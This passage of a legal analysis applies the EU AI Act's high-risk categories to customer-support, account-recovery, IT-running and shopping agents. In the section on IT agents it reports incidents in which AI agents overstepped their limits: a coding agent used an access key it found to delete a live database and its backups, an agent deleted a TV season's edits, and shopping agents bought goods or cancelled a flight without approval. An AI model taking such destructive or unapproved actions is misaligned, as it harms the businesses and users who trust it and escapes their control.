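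**Debt collection.** Sending everybody the same reminder is not a listed use. Many collectors would rather rank debtors by how likely they are to pay and choose whom to call first. Such a ranking literally evaluates willingness to pay, and it may also amount to a credit score. However, the Commission ties high-risk scores to the purpose of determining access to financial resources or essential services, and the order of phone calls doesn't determine either. Whether the ranking is high-risk therefore remains open. If the company also uses it to decide which lines to cut, the system is high-risk even if that isn't its main purpose, but the provider has to meet the requirements only for that purpose.

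A provider whose agent comes under Annex III point 5(b) is unlikely to qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption, because predicting whether somebody will pay is profiling. McCann FitzGerald expects this to apply to many systems that assess creditworthiness.

Point 5(b) covers only the evaluation of natural persons, so an agent that assesses limited companies from their accounts is outside it. Sole traders are harder to classify. The Commission counts them as natural persons, but it also says that a system scoring the owner of an unincorporated business isn't evaluating a natural person if it uses only business data. That test may work for a wholesaler's credit department, but it is hard to apply to a plumber who uses one phone contract for work and home. A support agent for both households and businesses can't rely on the distinction, because evaluating natural persons only has to be one of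 its purposes.

### Help with credit applications and complaints

The Commission also discusses two kinds of support agents used by banks. One helps people apply for credit: it explains terms, helps with the form and may tell applicants how particular answers could affect their chances of approval. The Commission places it outside 5(b) because it takes no part in the formal assessment.

That is convincing for an agent that explains what "net income" means. It is less convincing for feedback on the chances of approval, which requires some model of how the lender assesses people. An applicant who hears that a €6,000 debt makes approval unlikely may not apply, in which case the lender never formally assesses them. A bank that relies on this example should keep the feedback general, because an agent that tells a named customer she would be refused has in substance evaluated her creditworthiness.

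The other kind handles complaints about decisions on loans or on health and life insurance. The Commission excludes it from the high-risk category as long as it does not also evaluate creditworthiness. An agent can therefore register a complaint, collect missing payslips, explain the reasons for a refusal and pass the file to an employee. If it can also overturn the refusal, it usually has to look at the applicant's finances again, which makes it part of the credit assessment, so the bank can't treat it as ordinary customer support.

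### Insurance claims

Whether point 5(c) covers agent C depends first on the kind of insurance. The point applies only to life and health insurance, so an agent that handles car, home or phone insurance claims is outside it. The Commission reads "health and life insurance" broadly, including accident and sickness cover, private long-term care insurance, personal pension products and policies that repay a loan when the borrower dies. It also reads the point as covering either risk assessment or pricing, although Annex III joins the two with "and".

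In one of the draft's examples, an agent that handles health insurance claims falls outside 5(c). The Commission reasons that checking whether a claim is valid and calculating the payout differ from assessing a customer's risk or setting a premium, though it accepts that the result may affect the customer's enjoyment of the insurance.

That concession is awkward because area 5 covers "access to and enjoyment of" essential services, and most people benefit from health insurance mainly when it pays their bills. The example is also hard to reconcile with the draft's own definition. The Commission describes risk assessment as evaluating a person's risk profile to decide, among other things, whether to "deliver" insurance services. It justifies the high-risk category partly by the possible effect on the performance of the insurance contract, and an insurer performs that contract mainly by paying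 claims.

But the wording of Annex III favours the Commission's result. A heading cannot add uses to a closed list. Point 5(a) expressly covers systems that grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim public benefits, while 5(c) contains nothing similar for insurers. Refusing a hospital bill would also be a stretch as "risk assessment", since the agent compares an invoice with the policy and need not predict anything about the patient. The Commission's example is probably a correct reading of the law, even though wrongly refusing a cancer treatment can do more harm than miscalculating a premium.

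The Act treats public and private health insurers differently in an odd way. If a public insurer uses an agent to decide whether a patient is entitled to coverage for a treatment, 5(a) probably applies, because the agent evaluates eligibility for healthcare benefits on behalf of a public authority. If a private insurer uses the same agent for the same treatment, the system is not high-risk.

A private insurer's claims agent can still come under 5(c) if it does more than settle claims. If it uses a customer's hospital bills to recommend a higher premium or an exclusion for back problems, it assesses and prices her risk. A harder case is an agent that receives a claim for heart surgery, searches old medical records for symptoms the customer did not disclose, and recommends cancelling the policy. The Commission treats a decision to revoke cover as risk assessment if it rests on an evaluation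 of the person's risk profile. Working out the customer's risk when she signed is arguably such an evaluation, so the claims example may not apply to this agent.

### Reading emotions from a caller's voice

A support agent can be high-risk because it recognises emotions, whatever it does with customers' money. Point 1(c) of Annex III covers emotion recognition, which the Act defines as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data come from technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking.

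One of the Commission's examples is a call-centre system that analyses customers' tone, pitch and volume. The system is high-risk whether the company uses the results to pass angry callers to an employee, to improve customer care or merely to compile statistics on satisfaction. This holds even if the system cannot identify the caller or anger is called an "attitude" instead of an emotion.

An agent that infers the same anger from typed words is not using biometric data, so 1(c) does not apply. The Commission treats the way a person types differently, because inferring emotions from keystrokes does rely on biometric data. The draft does not cover a phone agent that turns speech into text and then analyses only the words. By the same logic, 1(c) should not apply to it, as long as the part that infers emotion receives no information about the voice itself.

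Some newer agents process the sound directly, without a transcript. Such an agent may learn to answer more gently when a caller shouts, although no component labels the caller as angry. Whether this counts as emotion recognition probably depends on intended purpose too. A vendor that advertises an agent as able to sense frustration has given it an emotion-recognition purpose, but a vendor that makes no such claim can fairly argue that its agent merely responds to speech. Detecting a raised voice or a whisper also does not trigger high-risk duties unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. For example, an agent can speak more quietly to a whispering caller without being high-risk, but it is high-risk if it treats whispering as a sign of fear.

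Because the definition includes intentions, it also covers some agents outside customer care. An agent that collects debts by phone and infers from hesitations whether the debtor intends to pay would fall under 1(c), even if 5(b) did not apply. An insurer's agent that listens for signs that a claimant intends to deceive probably would too.

Companies that monitor both sides of a call face a stricter rule for their staff than for their customers. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces except for medical and safety reasons, and the law firm CMS gives a call centre that uses voice recognition to track its employees' emotions as an example of a prohibited practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has not separated mood from emotion, so it is unclear whether the ban covers mood detection. A company that analyses customers' voices would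 be wise to exclude its employees' voices.

The Commission is concerned partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and because systems for detecting emotions are not very reliable. Both problems also affect text. A chat agent that mistakes a foreign customer's blunt wording for hostility and closes her case makes much the same error as a voice agent that misreads her tone. The distinction between voice and text can be defended on privacy grounds, since people can choose their words more easily than they can control their voices, but it has little to do with the harm a mistake causes. Agent A could be classified as high-risk because it measures callers' irritation, while its power to disconnect them would not affect the classification.

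### Agents that settle disputes

Point 8(a) covers some AI systems that help to resolve disputes, such as customer complaints. It applies to AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and to AI "used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", which means settling a dispute outside court, for example through arbitration, mediation or an ombudsman. Under *Recital 61*, a system used in alternative dispute resolution is high-risk when the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

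An agent that settles complaints for the company that deploys it does not meet this description. The Commission defines alternative dispute resolution as involving an impartial body, and a phone company is a party to disputes with its own customers. A settlement can have a legal effect, as when a customer accepts €50 in full settlement and gives up a larger claim, but no impartial body is involved. An agent that prepares the company's submissions to an ombudsman should also fall outside 8(a), because the Commission excludes tools that parties to court proceedings use.

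The ombudsman's own agent may be high-risk if it reads both sides' files, works out whether the disconnection breached the contract and drafts a decision. If the decision binds the company, the system is high-risk, even if the customer can reject the decision. If the ombudsman only issues recommendations or helps the parties reach a voluntary agreement, the Commission considers that the procedure has no legal effects and that the system is not high-risk. Some bodies run both kinds of procedure, and a system built for both should count as high-risk because one listed purpose is enough.

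Whether a decision is binding depends on national law, so the same agent could be high-risk when an ombudsman uses it in one member state but not in another. This seems to conflict with the Commission's statement elsewhere in the draft that classification has a uniform effect across the EU. The part on dispute resolution may still change. The SCC Arbitration Institute and several other arbitration bodies sent a joint letter to the consultation.

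Online marketplaces are a harder case. When a buyer says that a parcel never arrived, the marketplace's agent may decide whether the seller has to return the money. The marketplace is neither buyer nor seller, so this decision resembles an arbitrator's. The agent is probably still not high-risk, for two reasons. For consumer disputes, the Commission refers to the official definition of a dispute resolution entity, which requires a place on a public list. The agent also usually applies the marketplace's refund policy, whereas point 8(a) of Annex III concerns the interpretation and application of law. However, the Commission gives no example of such an agent, and the wording of Annex III does not settle the question.

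Consumers who go to a recognised dispute resolution body have some protection however the AI system is classified. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2013/11/EU* (2025), the body should tell both sides in advance if it uses automated means to reach decisions, including whether to take the case. Either side should be able to have a qualified person at the body review the outcome. These safeguards also cover non-binding recommendations and software too simple to count as AI. They do not cover the company's own complaints agent, which usually deals with the customer first.

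### Verdicts for agents A and C

In the last column, "Act" means the verdict follows from Annex III read with the Act's definitions and recitals. "Draft" means the verdict depends on the European Commission's interpretation, which the final guidelines or a court could change.

| What the agent does | Closest point | High-risk? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants or refuses a refund | None | No | Act |
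| Changes a plan without assessing ability to pay | None | No | Act |
| Cuts off a line under a fixed rule on overdue bills | 5(b) | Probably not | Act; no example in the draft |
| Cuts off a line after judging whether the customer will pay | 5(b) | Probably | Draft |
| Offers everyone the same payment plan | 5(b) | No | Act |
| Sets instalments after assessing what the customer can afford | 5(b) | Probably | Draft |
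| Ranks debtors only to decide whom to call first | 5(b) | Open | Neither settles it |
| Judges ability to pay solely for non-essential services | 5(b) | No | Draft; 5(b) contains no such limit |
| Sets prices from a credit score that a separate system produced | 5(b) | No | Draft |
| Helps with a credit application and comments on the chances of approval | 5(b) | No | Draft |
| Handles a complaint about a loan without reassessing the applicant | 5(b) | No | Act, confirmed in the draft |
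| Pays or refuses a motor or home insurance claim | 5(c) | No | Act |
| Pays or refuses a private health insurance claim | 5(c) | No | Draft, with support from the Act's wording |
| Uses health claims to change a customer's premium or cover | 5(c) | Yes | Act, confirmed in the draft |
| Infers a caller's emotions or intentions from the voice | 1(c) | Yes | Act, confirmed in the draft |
| Infers a customer's mood from typed text | 1(c) | No | Act, confirmed in the draft |
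| Settles complaints for the company that deploys it | 8(a) | No | Draft |
| Drafts an ombudsman's binding decisions | 8(a) | Yes | Act, confirmed in the draft |

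## Account-recovery, identity-check and fraud-blocking agents

Agent B, which restores lost e-mail and social media accounts, is not high-risk in ordinary use. Annex III does not mention access to online accounts, and three exclusions cover the tasks that come closest to a listed use: biometric verification, financial fraud detection, and cybersecurity. Each exclusion relates to a particular use in the annex, so none exempts security software in general.

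### The steps of a recovery

Suppose a man loses the phone that receives his login codes and can't open the e-mail account he has had since 2009. From a new laptop, he asks the provider's agent to send the codes to a different address. The agent finds the account, checks that he is the owner, looks for signs of fraud, replaces the recovery address and lets him in. If it refuses, he may lose the account for good.

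| Step | Closest point in Annex III | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the claim and finds the account | None | No | Handling a request is not a listed use |
| Asks for a backup code or about past use | None | No | The check uses no biometric data |
| Compares a selfie video with an earlier photograph | 1(a), remote biometric identification | No | Point 1(a) excludes biometric verification |
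| Weighs fraud signals, such as an unfamiliar device | 5(b), creditworthiness | No | The agent judges who he is, not whether he will pay |
| Changes the recovery address | None | No | No point covers account settings |
| Restores or refuses access | None | No | No point covers access to an online account |

These verdicts follow from the wording of the Act. The rule that linked systems count as one doesn't change them, because their combined purpose is to decide who gets into an account, which isn't on the high-risk list either. The agent may well be profiling the man when it uses fraud signals from his behaviour and location to judge whether to trust him, but that alone does not make it high-risk.

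Companies already offer most of these steps. Meta's *Customer support* page advertises an AI support assistant that can reset passwords and "resolve account problems from start to finish". Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) describes systems that recognise a person's usual devices and locations, and an optional selfie video for people who have lost access. An authority judging the assistant's intended purpose from these materials would find that it takes consequential actions but has no use that the Act lists as high-risk.

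### Checking one face or searching many

Point 1(a) of Annex III covers remote biometric identification. The European Commission divides the definition into three conditions. The system must be intended to identify people from biometric data, it must do so without their active involvement (typically at a distance), and it must compare their data with a reference database.

Biometric verification is a one-to-one check that a person is who they claim to be. The user has already said which account is theirs, and the agent compares their face only with the account holder's. Point 1(a) of Annex III excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm a claimed identity. The Commission's examples include unlocking a smartphone, logging in to a bank account and confirming the identity of someone who phones the bank.

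Recital 17 explains that biometric verification is excluded because it is likely to have a minor impact on fundamental rights compared with systems that can process many people's biometric data without their active involvement. This comparison with surveillance is convincing for unlocking a phone, whose owner can type a PIN if the camera fails to recognise them. It is less convincing for account recovery, which people usually turn to when their other ways in have failed.

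Paragraph 136 of the Commission's draft guidelines describes verification more narrowly than the Act does. It refers to biometric data stored on a device, a passport or an ID card, or in an encrypted database to which only the individual holds the key. A platform that keeps an old photograph on its own servers may not fit that description, but Article 3(36) of the Act requires only a one-to-one comparison with data the person provided earlier. Even if the narrower description prevailed, the selfie check would not be remote identification, because the man takes an active part by filming his own face.

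An agent is harder to classify if it compares the selfie with the owner's photograph and then searches for the same face among 40,000 people whom the platform has caught stealing accounts. The search compares one face with many, so verification is no longer the system's sole purpose. Whether it amounts to remote identification depends on active involvement, and the Commission's examples lead to different answers. An automated border gate that compares a traveller's face with her passport only verifies her identity, but if it also searches a criminal database, the Commission considers it remote identification. The Commission does not consider a stadium camera that checks arriving fans against a list of banned people to be remote identification, because the fans have to step in front of the camera to get in, although the traveller at the border has to do the same.

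One way to reconcile these examples is to ask which check the person knowingly takes part in. The traveller presents herself for a passport check, and the database search runs in the background. In another Commission example, notices tell visitors to a fenced event area about the biometric checks, and the visitors then stand in a marked zone facing the sensor. The Commission considers them actively involved, although the system compares them with a watchlist of terrorism suspects. On this reading, a platform that tells users it will search their selfie against a list of known thieves is probably outside point 1(a), while one that mentions only an identity check runs a real risk of being inside it. The Commission also requires people to participate actively, so notice alone is not enough.

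The search is easier to classify as remote identification if the person did not present their face for it. Suppose a thief takes over an account and posts a photograph of himself, and the agent searches for his face among the platform's other users. He plays no active part in that search. The Commission also gives the example of technology that finds the writer of a fraudulent message by matching their typing rhythm with stored samples, which it counts as remote identification. An agent that compares a user's typing only with the account owner's earlier typing performs a one-to-one check.

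### Fraud detection and frozen bank accounts

Point 5(b), on creditworthiness, exempts AI systems that detect financial fraud. The Commission's typical example is a tool that spots forged identity documents or altered bank statements. The Commission distinguishes tools like this, which look for patterns and anomalies, from those that assess whether somebody is able or willing to repay a loan. The exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main intended use, but it still holds if a lender later uses the system's output in a credit assessment.

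Agent B doesn't need this exception because it doesn't assess anyone's credit. A bank's fraud-blocking agent usually doesn't need it either. Suppose such an agent stops three transfers to a new payee at two in the morning and freezes the account. The customer may be unable to pay her rent until the bank releases the money. But freezing an account is not a listed use, and the agent has judged whether she made the transfers, not whether she pays her debts.

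The exception matters more when a lender checks loan applications, because the same facts can suggest both fraud and inability to pay. If an applicant declares a monthly salary of €4,000 but her bank statements show €1,500, she may have forged a document, and she may also be unable to afford the loan. In paragraph 297, the Commission says that a system that produces credit scores for access to loans is high-risk regardless of its other purposes. A lender might still argue that its fraud tool may also assess ability to pay, because paragraph 307 requires fraud detection to precede all the system's other purposes, which seems to allow a secondary one. A lender would be safer keeping the two assessments in separate systems.

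The exception does not cover systems that look for money laundering or terrorist financing, because the Commission does not regard these crimes as financial fraud. Such systems are still not high-risk unless their provider also intends them to assess creditworthiness, so an agent that closes a customer's account on suspicion of money laundering is usually outside the category too.

### Security software and critical infrastructure

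The third exclusion, in Recital 55, concerns point 2 of Annex III, which covers safety components in critical infrastructure. A component used solely for cybersecurity is not a safety component, because point 2 is meant for systems that protect people and property from physical harm, such as one that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Paragraph 187 of the draft excludes systems such as software that helps to detect unauthorised access, so that customers hear about it before anyone misuses their password, and software that detects suspicious e-mail addresses. Both do something close to what agent B does when it weighs fraud signals.

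An e-mail provider may well be part of a country's critical infrastructure, since the relevant list of services includes public electronic communications and cloud computing. Agent B would still fall outside point 2, with or without the recital, because it prevents account theft rather than physical damage.

Similarly, under Recital 54, biometric systems intended solely for cybersecurity and the protection of personal data should not be high-risk. A platform that searches other users' photographs for a thief's face would probably rely on this recital. The Commission mentions it in its list of systems outside point 1(a), but its example is software that anonymises personal data, which is very different from searching for a suspect. The platform would also have to show that it uses the results for no other purpose. A recital can help to interpret the Act but cannot override its articles or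 annexes, so this argument is weaker than one based on the exclusion for verification, which is part of point 1(a) itself.

### Letting in a thief

Agent B might let in an impostor or lock out the owner, but neither error affects its classification, because the provider intends the agent to restore accounts to their owners.

Account takeovers often lead to lock-outs, since a thief who gets in can change the password. Both problems are older than AI agents. In *Meta Account Takeovers and Lockouts* (2024), a letter published by the US National Association of Attorneys General, state attorneys general told Meta they had seen a "dramatic and persistent spike" in complaints about takeovers and lock-outs on Facebook and Instagram.

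Meta has since turned to AI. It reported in December 2025 that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% worldwide in a year, and that its success rate in recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the United States and Canada. In March 2026, it launched its AI support assistant globally and began using it for login problems, starting with selected cases in those two countries (Meta, 2026).

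The largest documented failure of a recovery agent followed within weeks, when Meta's AI-assisted recovery tool for Instagram sent password reset links to e-mail addresses that did not belong to the account holders. Thieves used the links to take over accounts that lacked two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April 2026, Meta discovered it on 31 May, and it affected 20,225 people. SecurityWeek reports that the affected accounts included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics retailer Sephora.

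The true number may be lower, because Meta counted every likely case and some owners may have reset their own passwords. Meta did not know whether the thieves had looked at personal information, but they could have reached private messages, phone numbers and dates of birth. Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the reset links, reset the passwords and put the accounts through a mandatory security check. It was also checking the other chatbots on its platforms, according to the newsletter this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026). The Maine record gives no figure for users in the EU.

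Meta told the authorities that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the e-mail address matched the account. That may be accurate, but the agent could start a password reset, and nothing between the request and the reset confirmed who was asking. The failure came at the step of accepting a new recovery address, for which the table above lists no closest point in Annex III.

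### Locking out the owner

An account owner's ordinary behaviour can look like theft. Meta's March announcement describes a takeover that its AI prevented, in which someone accessed an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Somebody who loses a phone on holiday and sets up a new one might do the same.

Google made this kind of mistake in November 2026, although with an automated security system, not a recovery agent. A developer's complaint that Google had disabled his account spread widely online, partly because he had been using Antigravity, a Google AI product, and other developers feared they could lose their accounts for using it. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part", attributed it to its anti-hijacking systems and said it was unrelated to AI use. *Account disabling was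 mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (IANS, 2026), a news agency report, adds that Google compared these systems to a bank's fraud monitoring and said they were wrong only in rare instances. The developer got his account back. Google promised to reduce false alarms and let more people recover suspended accounts by text message.

Systems that enforce a platform's rules have also locked users out. In July 2026, Washenko (2026) reported in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* that a bug may have caused the chat platform Discord to wrongly ban about 8,200 accounts since May. The same month, Constantin (2026) described in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* how AI moderation deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and how appeals often led only to more AI.

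Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts on 24 September 2026. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) relays her story from The Canadian Press and CBC News. She could reach only AI chatbots, which could not solve the problem. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and she could not appeal again. Meta did not answer The Canadian Press's questions directly and pointed to a support page. In March, Meta had said people would continue to play a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. The reports don't establish whether an employee reviewed Ault's case, though a decision within minutes makes a careful review unlikely.

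The support agent did not necessarily cause the lock-out in these cases, but an agent that cannot reverse a wrong decision may leave the owner no better off than one that made it. Europeans have had similar trouble with older procedures. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2024) describes a user who said that Instagram had suspended or deleted their account after a hack. The user complained in December 2023, and the Commission recorded a settlement ten months later. A second Commission record, about another hacked Instagram account, covers more than eight months.

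### When agent B becomes high-risk

The classification changes if the provider gives the agent a purpose that is on the list. For example, an online shop that lets customers pay later might have its agent restore a customer's login and also lower her credit limit because her new address and device suggest she is a worse risk. The agent then evaluates her creditworthiness, so point 5(b) applies. If it only reports suspected fraud to a separate credit system, the fraud exception should keep it out of the high-risk category.

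Agents that check logins to public benefits accounts are harder to classify. An agent that only confirms a claimant's identity does not evaluate her entitlement to benefits, so it probably falls outside point 5(a), even though a refused login may delay her money. If it also treats a suspicious login as a reason to stop her payments or flag her claim for investigation, it is high-risk. The fraud exception does not apply, because it covers only point 5(b).

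The exclusion for biometric verification takes a face check on workers out of point 1(a), but not out of point 4(b), which covers decisions to end a working relationship. A delivery platform may ask couriers for a selfie before each shift to make sure that nobody else is using their account. If the agent closes the account when the faces do not match, the courier loses the job, and the Commission treats the permanent closure of an online tutor's account as termination. Resetting a courier's forgotten password is not a listed use. Refusing to reset it is harder to classify, because the refusal stops the courier from working, but the agent is doing the same thing it does for the platform's customers. A platform that uses one agent for both couriers and customers would do well to let it restore workers' accounts but not close them.

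## Agents that run IT systems or spend money

For agent E, which runs a business's IT systems, the closest part of Annex III is point 2, which covers AI systems meant to serve as safety components for critical digital infrastructure, for road traffic, or for water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. An agent that can take a company offline normally falls outside point 2, which concerns physical danger rather than lost data or interrupted service.

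### What counts as a safety component

A safety component is a part whose function is to protect people or property from physical harm. For critical infrastructure, the European Commission asks in its draft guidelines whether an AI system directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. Six functions qualify: detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm, detecting maintenance needs that may directly lead to physical harm if neglected, preventing the harm, limiting it, reducing its consequences, and controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function.

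A component does not count as a safety component if it is designed solely to prevent non-physical harm, such as an infringement of rights, or solely to prevent damage caused by third parties. Software used only for cybersecurity does not count either. An agent that protects a customer database from accidental deletion is therefore outside point 2, even if losing the data would put the company out of business.

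The Commission's examples show how it applies the test:

| AI system | Sector | High-risk? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Digital | Yes | Prevents damage to the centre and harm to people |
| Manages trouble tickets (reports of faults) | Digital | No | Only improves service and operations |
| Optimises a network or predicts its load | Digital | No | Only improves service and operations |
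| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Road | Yes | Limits possible harm to road users and vehicles |
| Analyses traffic flow without changing anything | Road | No | Gives insights; traffic can run without it |
| Translates between a control centre and drivers | Road | Yes | Contributes to the safety of public transport |
| Predicts when roads need maintenance | Road | No | Only one of several precautions |

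The fire alarm controller and the network optimiser may run in the same building for the same operator, but only the alarm controller is there to protect people, who may die in a fire if it fails. An optimiser failure may also lead to harm, for example if a city loses its internet connection and somebody can't call for help. Recital 55 justifies point 2 by referring to failures that could endanger life and health on a large scale and appreciably disrupt social and economic life. Under the Commission's test, disruption without physical danger is not enough.

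The examples do not all fit the test. A translation tool counts, although it protects the road network's physical integrity only indirectly. Detecting a need for maintenance is one of the six functions, but the maintenance tool does not count because other safeguards exist. The Commission says that a backup system that could prevent the harm is relevant. But it also classifies a system that detects heavy vehicles on weak bridges as high-risk while calling it an additional safety measure, comparable to an emergency button. A provider whose agent schedules inspections of power lines can find support for classifying it as high-risk or for not doing so.

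### Operators that a member state has identified

The Commission concludes that a system comes under point 2 only if it is intended for use by an organisation that a member state has identified as a critical entity. The AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law under which member states identify these organisations, which provide essential services. In the digital sector, they could include providers of cloud services, data centres and telecoms networks, and operators of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones.

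A critical entity does not have to tell its suppliers about its status. A vendor could therefore sell the same fire alarm controller to two data centres without knowing that only one is a critical entity. The Commission says vendors can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and customers can demand compliance in their contracts without saying why. This fits badly with its general rule that the provider classifies a system before selling it. A vendor that sells safety software to the listed sectors should probably treat it as high-risk.

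A court could also reject the Commission's condition. The definition that the Act borrows covers assets, facilities and networks necessary for an essential service, and it doesn't obviously depend on whether a member state has listed the operator.

### Deleted databases and interrupted services

If agent E deletes the customer database of an online shop, point 2 does not apply, because the shop is not in a listed sector and the agent has no safety function. Point 2 also does not apply if the agent takes a cloud service offline. The sector is listed and the operator may be a critical entity, but restarting servers is not a safety function. Point 2 does not mention hospitals, so an agent that runs a hospital's appointment system is also outside it. Nannini and colleagues list no Annex III use for agents that write and deploy code.

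In April 2026, a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identifies the company as the startup PocketOS and the agent as Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus model. By Smith's account, the agent was working on a routine task when it found an access key in the code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted both the database and the backups. If so, even a classification based on the permissions a company means to grant might have missed the risk, because the agent found the key by itself.

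The cause of another incident is disputed. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report about Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. In December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make some changes, and the agent reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon says the cause was not AI but a person who misconfigured access controls. It also says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. Both accounts may be right, since an agent can take a destructive action only if its access allows it. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

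An AI agent in the EU reportedly destroyed more work when it deleted a full season of a Swedish TV show. In October 2026, TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* put the loss at "hundreds of days" of production work and said that the premiere had been postponed. The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, though Cyera sells security software and has an interest in a high number.

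None of the agents in these three incidents appears to have had a use listed in Annex III. Agent E's classification would change if its provider gave it a safety task. An electricity supplier might use it to monitor the temperature of transformers and cut the power before one catches fire, or to check that a separate emergency shutdown program is running and restart it if it stops. Supervising a safety system is one of the six functions, so the agent would be high-risk in both cases if the supplier is a critical entity. Access to the server that runs the shutdown program would not be enough on its own to make the agent high-risk.

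Agent E could also be high-risk because of how it assigns work to staff. Managing trouble tickets is outside point 2, but an agent that gives the difficult tickets to the technicians with the best records is allocating work based on individual behaviour, which comes under point 4(b). Point 4(b) does not cover assigning each ticket to whoever is on duty.

### Dangerous failures of ordinary software

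Article 3(14) of the Act also counts a part as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its function. The Commission uses this test in its chapter on product safety but leaves it out of its list of six functions for critical infrastructure.

The difference could matter for an agent that updates the computers in an electricity supplier's control room. Its provider may intend it only to save time. But if a faulty update blanks the operators' screens while engineers are working on a power line, somebody could die. The agent has none of the six functions, so it is outside point 2 on the Commission's reading, but it is arguably a safety component if judged by the consequences of its failure.

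The AI Omnibus entered into force about ten weeks after the Commission published its draft, and it strengthens the argument for including this agent in the high-risk category. Its exclusion for software that merely automates work does not cover systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. Both rules are in Article 6, on classification, and apply "for the purposes of this Regulation", not just to the product-safety route. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* says that they apply only from 2 August 2028, eight months after the Annex III duties start, but the definition in Article 3(14) already includes the same test of whether failure would endanger health and safety.

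The main counterargument is that point 2 covers systems "intended to be used as safety components", which suggests the provider must have a protective purpose in mind. The final guidelines should settle this. Until then, a provider that sells agents for control rooms would be unwise to rely on the six functions alone.

The wider definition would still not cover a deleted customer database. The European Commission's chapter on product safety excludes purely financial loss, reputational harm and minor service degradation from the meaning of "endangers". The danger must also be more than theoretical.

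### Agents inside regulated products

The Annex I route covers regulated products that need an independent check before sale. An agent that runs servers or buys goods online is not normally such a product, but it can become part of one if a manufacturer builds it into a boiler or a lift, for example.

A household agent that sets the heating according to the family's routine is not a safety component, in the Commission's view, if its errors lead only to a cold house or a higher bill. An agent that adjusts how a gas boiler burns fuel is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, even if its only purpose is to save energy. Software that times the closing of lift doors may also count because an error could injure somebody. The Commission expects most AI in household appliances to fall outside the definition, but mentions smart door locks and child locks as possible exceptions.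 An agent that unlocks the front door for couriers therefore needs a closer look than one that orders milk.

An agent that runs on a remote server can still be high-risk under this route, which also covers software updates, add-ons and remote services. Some product laws let a manufacturer replace the independent check with its own if it follows official standards. According to the draft, the product is still high-risk in that case, although the Omnibus confirms that the manufacturer can keep using its own check. A product that needs an independent check only because of risks such as radio interference is not high-risk under this route.

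High-risk status also has less effect in some sectors. A car's built-in agent may well be a safety component if it helps to steer, but cars are in Section B of Annex I, where the duties in Articles 9 to 27 do not apply directly. If the agent only pays for parking, it is not a safety component, because its mistakes cost money and endanger nobody. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission has to write the relevant AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, with effect from 2 August 2028.

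### Buying, booking and trading for a consumer

Agent D, which shops for a consumer, matches no use in Annex III. It may accept a seller's terms and spend the user's money, but Annex III lists neither, regardless of the amount spent.

No point in Annex III covers booking or cancelling a ticket, although the Commission suggests that transport may be an essential private service. An agent that trades shares could quickly lose a user's savings without being high-risk. If it gives investment advice, it may come under MiFID II, the EU's law on investment services, which Nannini and colleagues list among the rules for finance agents. They also conclude that business agents that check invoices and trigger payments are high-risk only if they assess creditworthiness.

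An added feature could make Agent D high-risk. If its provider also offers credit and has the agent judge whether the user will repay, point 5(b) applies. Filling in another lender's application for the user should not trigger that point, just as a bank's own application helper does not. An agent that infers from the user's voice that she is sad, and suggests a treat, recognises emotions under point 1(c). The Commission classifies a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood as high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results, so working for the user does not exempt the agent.

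The documented losses from unwanted purchases are small so far. In 2025, a Washington Post journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen for delivery without approval, for $31.43 in total, according to the AI Incident Database's *Report 5066*. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, November 2026) describes an investor who received 72 eggs that were not on his shopping list. The agent's messages indicate that it put the eggs in the cart and that he checked out himself. If so, he approved the purchase without noticing the eggs.

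An AI agent's booking mistakes can cost money. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) reports that the assistant Instinct cancelled a user's flight and ran up a $200 restaurant no-show fee. Payment, consumer and liability law, rather than the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, determine whether the user, the seller or the agent's provider bears such a loss.

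## What the AI Act requires of agents that are not high-risk

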